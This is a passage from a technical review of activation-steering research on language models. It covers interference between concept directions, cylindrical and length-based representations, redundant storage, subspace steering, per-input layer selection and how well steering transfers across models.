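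In a real model, each overlap is much smaller. If 100,000 concepts had random directions in 4,096 dimensions, adding one direction of length 1 would typically change another concept's score by 1/64. The combined size of these side effects, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, would still be about 5, compared with an intended change of 1. We can't tell from geometry alone whether this matters, because later layers may ignore many small changes.

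A few unrelated concepts can apparently coexist with little interference. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports cosines close to zero at all depths between vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). It also reports that steering all three attributes together succeeded more often than prompting in every model tested. This is better evidence than the cosines, which would be small by chance alone in so many dimensions.

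#### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao and colleagues use overlap between concepts to explain why steering is unreliable. For a given prompt, they take the difference between the activation for the model's ordinary answer and the activation for an answer that expresses the target concept. This difference forms the axis of an imaginary cylinder and is the sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

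A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along this axis. According to the hypothesis, the component perpendicular to the axis can either help the target concept appear or strengthen competing concepts, depending on its direction. Gao and colleagues call the range of helpful perpendicular directions a sensitive sector, and argue that these sectors differ between prompts.

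To look for the cylinder, they trained 20 vectors of increasing length for each prompt to make the model produce a target answer. In Gemma-2B-IT, three directions accounted for about 95% of the variation among these vectors. But all 20 vectors began as multiples of the same difference vector and went through only 30 training steps, so they would probably have stayed close to a few directions even if the hypothesis were false.

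The loss on the target answer varied by 6.05 along the cylinder's axis and by 0.51 around it. For a cylinder built from random directions, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. The angle around the axis therefore affected the loss, but only about a twelfth as much as the position along it.

In another test, Gao and colleagues reduced the sideways part of a difference-of-means vector. The target concept then appeared only at a higher coefficient, but the text also stayed coherent at higher coefficients. The sideways part therefore contributes both to producing the concept and to making the text less coherent.

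Gao and colleagues also compared prompts with similar difference vectors. If such prompts had the same sensitive sectors, the concept should appear at similar coefficients, but the correlation was −0.034. They conclude that the difference vector doesn't reveal the sensitive sector. A noisy measure of when the concept first appears could also produce a correlation near zero. The experiments give reasonable evidence that the sideways part matters, but not that overlap between concepts is the reason.

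### Concepts stored as lengths

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found an encoding in which concepts have no directions of their own. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single vector as they go, to memorise and repeat up to nine random symbols.

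The smallest networks stored symbols from different positions along the same directions, but at different scales. The number 3.72 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in a similar way. Subtracting 0.2 changes the second digit from 7 to 5, and subtracting 2 changes the first from 3 to 1. With this code, the coefficient determines which symbol changes rather than how strongly the edit acts.

Csordás and colleagues tried to change symbols by replacing a separate linear subspace for each position. This never worked in networks with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, but it worked 91% of the time with 512 numbers and 100% with 1,024. An edit scaled to match the position worked 83% to 95% of the time across all the network sizes.

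The result disproves the claim that neural networks always represent concepts as directions. It is weak evidence about language models, because they have a different architecture and much longer vectors, and because the larger networks in the same experiment used linear subspaces.

Length seems to carry some information in Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues varied the degree of certainty about the day in sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the wording became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it towards the other day. At an even split between the two days, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. A larger coefficient along a day's direction might therefore also make the model more certain of the day, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

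In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) describe a concept as a region with limits on both direction and length. They fit each region to 50 examples, and it includes every direction within a certain angle of an axis and every length between those of the shortest and longest examples. On average, 94.3% of new examples fell inside the region.

That figure is little evidence that the shape is right, because about 94% of new examples should fall inside the limits whatever the true shape is. There are three limits, one on the angle and two on the length, and each is set by the most extreme of 50 earlier examples. A new example has about a 1 in 51 chance of falling outside any one of them.

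The share of examples inside the region that have the concept is a more useful measure. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a region that didn't separate them would score 50%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 79% for concepts defined by particular words, but only 57% for meanings that people had labelled. The regions contain the labelled meanings but barely separate them from everything else.

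### Concepts stored more than once

If a model stores a concept twice, a probe's direction may capture only one copy. In Jiang's example, h = (y, y) stores the value y twice. If y rises from 0 to 1, the difference of means is (1, 1), and adding it changes both copies. A probe that relies only on the first copy has the direction (1, 0). Adding that direction leaves the second copy unchanged, so later layers receive conflicting values.

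If a model holds two copies of the same information, deleting one without harm may only mean that later layers used the other. A harmful deletion can also be misleading, because the information may remain in the other copy even if later layers don't use it.

Jiang studied a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested. Deleting the direction that a probe had found for nesting depth reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe trained on the edited activations was still 100% accurate. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the edit removed the information.

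In larger models, the information can occupy hundreds of dimensions. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, a model without attention, to track whether a sequence had contained an odd number of ones so far. Removing 256 of the 768 dimensions in each model's activations, using directions found by successive probes, eliminated 71% of Pythia's accuracy above chance and 89% of Mamba's, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. In 12 of the 16 runs, a linear probe could still do better than guessing after the removal, so removing the information completely might have reduced accuracy further.

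Jiang deleted 23 directions from one small model. New probes then performed close to chance, but the model still solved the task. It may have stored the answer in a form that no linear probe can read.

Deleting one direction also did the most harm well before the layer where the probe was most accurate. On the bracket task in Pythia-160M, deletion did the most harm at layer 7, and the probe was most accurate at layer 11. The corresponding layers were 9 and 22 in Pythia-410M, and 19 and 23 in Mamba-130M. The exact layers are uncertain because the damage varied greatly between training runs. The pattern is still another reason to doubt assumption 3, although deleting a direction is a different edit from adding one.

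### What more flexible edits gain

One direction may be enough for a yes/no change even if the concept has several dimensions, because any direction that moves the model from "no" to "yes" can work. Researchers have described refusal both as one direction and as a cone of directions, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) steers it with a subspace of several directions. Categories such as animals or countries are a harder test of steering along one direction, because the model should be able to produce many different members.

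Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method describes the part of activation space that represents a category. The researchers drew random points from it and moved the model's activation towards each one:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs, where s = Lq + b

Here L contains between 1 and 16 directions, q contains random coefficients for them, and b is the average activation for the category. A language model rated the replies on how clearly they expressed the category, how fluent they were, how well they followed the prompt and how many different members of the category they mentioned. The combined score ranges from 0 to 2.

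In Gemma-3-1B, a subspace built from differences of means averaged a score of 1.59, compared with 1.04 for a single difference of means and 0.98 for prompting. The table gives the scores for days in three other models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single difference of means | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Subspace from differences of means | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
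| Curve through the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The subspaces did much better than single directions, but the extra dimensions explain only part of the gain. Scores changed little between 1 and 16 directions, but removing the average b lowered them considerably. In Gemma-3-1B, even random points around b scored 1.39, though this worked much less well in the other models. Moving the activation to the right region may matter as much as choosing the right directions within it.

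The comparison also puts single directions at a disadvantage. They had no average b, and Appapogu and colleagues describe drawing coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the samples would have pushed away from the concept. The recipe instead adds a vector with a chosen sign. Appapogu and colleagues avoided this because the replies tended to repeat a few members of the category. Their results support using a subspace to produce varied members, but they don't show that a subspace would be better for reducing sycophancy.

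Following the curve gave the highest score for days in Gemma-3-27B, but did worse than steering within the subspace in Llama-3.1-8B and about the same in Qwen-3.5-4B. This method also requires values with a natural order, so it doesn't apply to animals or countries. For days, prompting beat every steering method in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with small trained changes to the attention matrices in every layer. The weight changes stay the same, but their effect on the activations depends on the text. On AxBench, where scores also range from 0 to 2, this method beat prompting in all six models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B (1.55 to 1.32) and Qwen3-4B (1.59 to 1.53). On a personality benchmark, the method and the best prompt both scored close to the maximum of 5.

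These gains don't show how much a nonlinear edit adds by itself, because the method also trains on many examples and changes every layer. The same weights serve all concepts, so the concept presumably has to appear in the input, and part of the improvement may come from teaching the model to follow such instructions better.

Jafari and colleagues also compared each concept's average change in activations with its difference of means, and found the two more alike for some concepts than for others. Where they are similar, a fixed vector already captures the direction of the average change.

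## Directions and layers that change from input to input

A fixed vector can match the average change a behaviour requires and still be wrong for many individual inputs. Early steering studies mostly reported averages, which hide this problem. Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked at individual questions instead in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024).

One study steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, it measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. The question's steerability is the slope of the best-fitting line through these seven results. Suppose the logit difference rises by 3 per unit of steering on one question and falls by 1 on another. The average steerability is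 1, which looks like success even though the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on the second question.

In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which Tan and colleagues call anti-steerable. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would do about as badly, so in these datasets the difference of means may have captured something other than the behaviour. But the count includes slopes just below zero, so a question can be counted as anti-steerable even if steering didn't change the model's answer.

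Some of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector shouldn't have favoured "A" or "B", but the model was still easier to steer towards "B" in one dataset and towards "A" in another.

They also tested the vectors under new instructions, such as a user message discouraging the behaviour. Vectors that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new ones, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

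### When the examples disagree about the direction

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) examined activations to find out why steering is unreliable. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets.

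Each training question gives its own difference vector, and the steering vector is their average. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger and more reliable effects in datasets where the difference vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. A high d′ also predicted successful steering.

When contexts need different directions, steering along the average direction forces a choice between a weak effect and large side effects. Suppose half of all contexts need a push of length 1 along (0.5, 0.87) and the other half need one along (0.5, −0.87). The average is (0.5, 0), and adding it in either context moves the activation only 0.25 along the needed direction. A coefficient of 4 restores the full push, but the added vector then has length 2, and its component at a right angle to the needed direction has length 1.73.

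Steering with an average direction can also move the activation the wrong way in a minority of contexts. If the correct vector is (1, 0) in three quarters of contexts and (−0.5, 0.87) in the rest, the average is about (0.63, 0.22). Adding that average in the minority contexts moves the activation about 0.12 backward along the correct direction.

Using too few examples can't explain much of the unreliability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, reports that in most datasets, steering vectors computed from 100 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with those computed from 500. The main experiments used 250, so more examples would have given nearly the same vector.

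Raising the agreement among the difference vectors doesn't necessarily improve steering either. The thesis compares seven kinds of prompt for obtaining the activations, which differ in whether they include an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Adding instructions or examples made the difference vectors agree much more but didn't reliably improve steering. The added text is the same in every pair, so it probably gives all the difference vectors a shared component that has little to do with the behaviour. Agreement is still useful for comparing datasets built in the same way.

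The seven prompt types produced different vectors, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effectiveness had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets, but the correlations across individual questions were much weaker, and some were negative. So when one vector doesn't steer the model well on a question, another vector for the same behaviour may work.

The thesis also reports that logistic regression separated the two groups with little overlap, even in datasets where steering worked badly. The classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on, so the large number of dimensions could explain the separation, as it did for Billa's probes. The result may therefore not be another case where a classifier can tell the groups apart but steering fails.

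### A useful direction may be costly to find

Tan and Braun each fixed one layer per model, so some of the steering failures they found may reflect poor settings. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, where "rank-1" means steering with a single direction, makes this its main reply to the sceptics. It argues that a useful direction often exists, but finding the right layer and coefficient can take many trials.

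The researchers tested 20 concepts, including sycophancy, humour and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors at every layer. In each trial, they steered the model at one layer with one coefficient on 100 other questions. A judge model rated how strongly the replies expressed the concept and how coherent they were, each from 0 to 100, and the trial's score was the average of the two ratings.

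#### Prompt-boundary alignment

To decide which layers to try first, the researchers measured how well the difference vectors agree at each layer ℓ:

A(ℓ) = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here N is 500, vᵢ is a difference vector at the last token of the prompt, and A(ℓ), the prompt-boundary alignment, is the average cosine between two difference vectors. The steering vector came from activations averaged over the reply, because that version steered better.

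Alignment also determines how much averaging shortens the vector. If every difference vector has length 1, the average of many has a length of about √A. In the example with two equally common directions, half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of −0.5, so the mean cosine, A, is 0.25. The average vector, (0.5, 0), has length √0.25 = 0.5.

An automatic search ran up to 50 trials, using earlier results to choose each new one. When it could use every layer, it needed 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found. Restricting it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment lowered this average to 8.2 trials, a reduction of 39.8%. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, but the restriction clearly lowered it for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points.

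These results show that alignment is better than no guidance, but the researchers didn't compare it with the simpler rule of considering only the 15 middle layers, which might have done well. In Gemma-3-27B, which has about 60 layers, the best setting was between layers 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, it was between layers 24 and 45 for all but one concept.

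#### Concept granularity

Some concepts took many trials even with this guidance. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to directions that rotate from question to question, and measure this with concept granularity:

G(ℓ) = γ(ℓ) / A(ℓ)

where γ(ℓ) is the average cosine between difference vectors for the same question under different instructions. They average G over all layers to get one number per concept. If the instructions agree perfectly on every question, but half the questions need (0.5, 0.87) and half need (0.5, −0.87), then γ is 1, A is about 0.25 and G is about 4.

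The measured values were much lower, from 0.73 to 1.30. A value below 1 means that vectors for the same question agree less than vectors in general. Two vectors for the same question always come from different instructions, whereas about a fifth of all other pairs share their instructions, so G falls below 1 if the wording of the instructions affects the vectors more than the question does. Low granularity can therefore result from sensitivity to the instructions as well as from a stable direction.

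Concepts with higher granularity needed more trials (correlation 0.44) and ended with lower best scores (correlation −0.46). Both figures are described as Pearson correlations in the abstract, but −0.46 is described as a rank correlation in the main text. In the published scores, the rank correlation between granularity and best score is about −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51 within each of the three models, so pooling the models didn't create the relationship. The relationship is still moderate, since a correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in best scores.

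### How far the search argument goes

The best scores support the claim that a single direction can work, at least in one model. A coherent reply with no trace of the concept scores about 50, because the score averages the two ratings. In Gemma-3-27B, the best setting scored at least 74 for every concept. In Gemma-2-2B, the best score was only 55.3 for "evil" and 57.2 for self-deprecation, so even a long search barely improved on not steering for those concepts.

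For Gemma-3-27B, the researchers also scored five prompts per concept. The best steering setting beat the average prompt for 10 of the 20 concepts, including sycophancy (84.8 to 77.6), but beat the best of the five prompts for only 3. For six of the seven concepts with the highest granularity, steering scored below the average prompt, in four cases by less than two points. The comparison with the average prompt gives steering an advantage, because the researchers chose its settings using the same questions that produced the final scores.

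Some poor results came from how the researchers built the vector. For references to the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma-3-27B, a few difference vectors were about ten times as long as the others and dominated the average. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging raised the best score by 6.5 points. Such repairs helped mostly with concepts with low granularity.

Variation between questions was harder to remove. It made up 42% of the variation around the average direction, while the instructions made up 16% and particular combinations of the two made up the remaining 42%. Giving the instructions different weights or dropping the least consistent pair changed the score by less than a point on average. The researchers conclude that no single vector can overcome the variation between questions. That goes beyond their evidence, because they tried only a few ways of combining the same difference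 vectors. A vector trained on the model's output, like those of Sinii and colleagues, might be a better compromise.

The study doesn't resolve the problem that Tan and colleagues found, because its score is an average over 100 questions and it doesn't report how many individual replies moved the wrong way. It shows that tests at a fixed layer and strength can underestimate how well a vector works on average, but a better setting may still fail on a large minority of inputs.

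### A different layer for each input

Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was "remarkably consistent" across datasets, but they measured this on averages. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee looked for the best layer for each question, using the same two models and 13 datasets of the same kind. On average, a question's best layer was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

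They built a tiny artificial model to show how this can happen. Each activation has two numbers, and the step from layer 1 to layer 2 turns negative numbers into zero. The behaviour scores lower if the second number ends up between 4 and 12. Both steering vectors raise the first number, which raises the behaviour's score. The layer 1 vector also lowers the second number by 6, while the layer 2 vector raises it by 4.

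For one input, the second number is −32 at layer 1. Steering at layer 1 lowers it to −38, which makes no difference because both values become zero, so steering there works. Steering at layer 2 raises the number from 0 to 4 and does harm. For another input, the second number is 16 at both layers. Steering at layer 1 lowers it to 10 and does harm, but steering at layer 2 raises it to 20 and works. The researchers chose the numbers to get this result, so the example shows only that, with one vector per layer, the layer where steering works can differ between inputs.

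Choosing the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best layer requires knowing the right answer and testing every layer. To choose a layer in advance, the researchers trained a small network for each behaviour to predict the best layer from a numerical summary of the prompt, produced by a separate text model.

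| Model | Steerability, best fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Steerable questions, best fixed layer | Steerable questions, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83% | 85% |

The gains are 19%, about a third of what ideal choices would give, and 12%, about a seventh. The comparison is still a fair test of the idea, because the fixed layer was already the best one for each behaviour. In the newer Qwen3-32B, the predicted layers raised the share of steerable questions from 52% to 78%.

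Using each question's second-best or third-best layer would also have beaten the fixed layer on average, but using the fourth-best would not, so the network doesn't need to pick the exact best layer. Part of the gain may come from steering strength rather than the choice of layer, since the experiment used the same coefficients at every layer.

Steerability measures how much more probability the model assigns to one given answer than to another. Even in the tests that the study calls open-ended, the researchers compared the probabilities of a good and a bad reply from a dataset. GPT-5.5 rated text that the steered models wrote themselves and found no loss of fluency or coherence, but it didn't rate whether the text showed the intended behaviour. The method also requires testing every layer for every training question, so it loses the advantage that made probe accuracy attractive, which was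 that it took little computation.

### From one model to another

A procedure that works in one model may also fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied function vectors, which Nadaf also used, and task vectors. Both are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads during a task. A task vector is a whole activation, recorded after a few examples, that replaces the model's own.

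The researchers used 11 tasks, such as naming antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They counted how often using a vector with no examples in the prompt reached at least 90% of the accuracy of a prompt with five examples. Function vectors with the usual settings did so in 20% of combinations of model and task, and task vectors in 35%. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised the figure for function vectors to 52%.

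The rise from 20% to 52% supports the argument that fixed settings make steering look worse than it is. But in nearly half the combinations, even the search found no setting that reached 90%. The true success rate may be lower than 52%, because the researchers kept the best result from many settings on only 50 test words. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' architectures that explained the differences.

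They also tested DoLa, which is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the last layer's token probabilities with logit-lens probabilities from an earlier layer. It improved the original LLaMA 7B's performance on TruthfulQA, but had little effect on most other models and made Qwen2-72B worse. In the models they examined, the correct and incorrect answers became more probable at the same layer, so an earlier layer's probabilities were of little use in distinguishing them.

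None of these methods adds a probe direction, so their results are only indirect evidence about the recipe. Liu and Sreedhar test it more directly in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. The questions invite common errors of judgement, such as ignoring how rare something is, and the "lure" is the tempting wrong answer.

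In Llama, raising the coefficient on a probe direction from −5 to +5 steadily reduced the share of lure answers from 69% to 31% on the three types of question where the models were most vulnerable, and every reply remained coherent. This is one of the clearer successes for a probe's own direction. In R1-Distill, the researchers tried the same procedure at four layers, including the one where the probe was most accurate. It produced only small, irregular changes, with a range of 5 percentage points at layer 31, although a probe could still tell the two kinds of case apart.

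The edit may have been too weak for R1-Distill. In follow-up tests, steering again had no effect on the answers, and it barely changed the model's predictions while it read the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar therefore don't rule out that a better-calibrated strength, or an edit that changes as the model writes, would work. The probe direction came from activations before the model had written anything, but how well a linear classifier could separate the cases changed as the model wrote out its reasoning. If the useful direction changes too, a reasoning model may need different vectors at different points in one answer.
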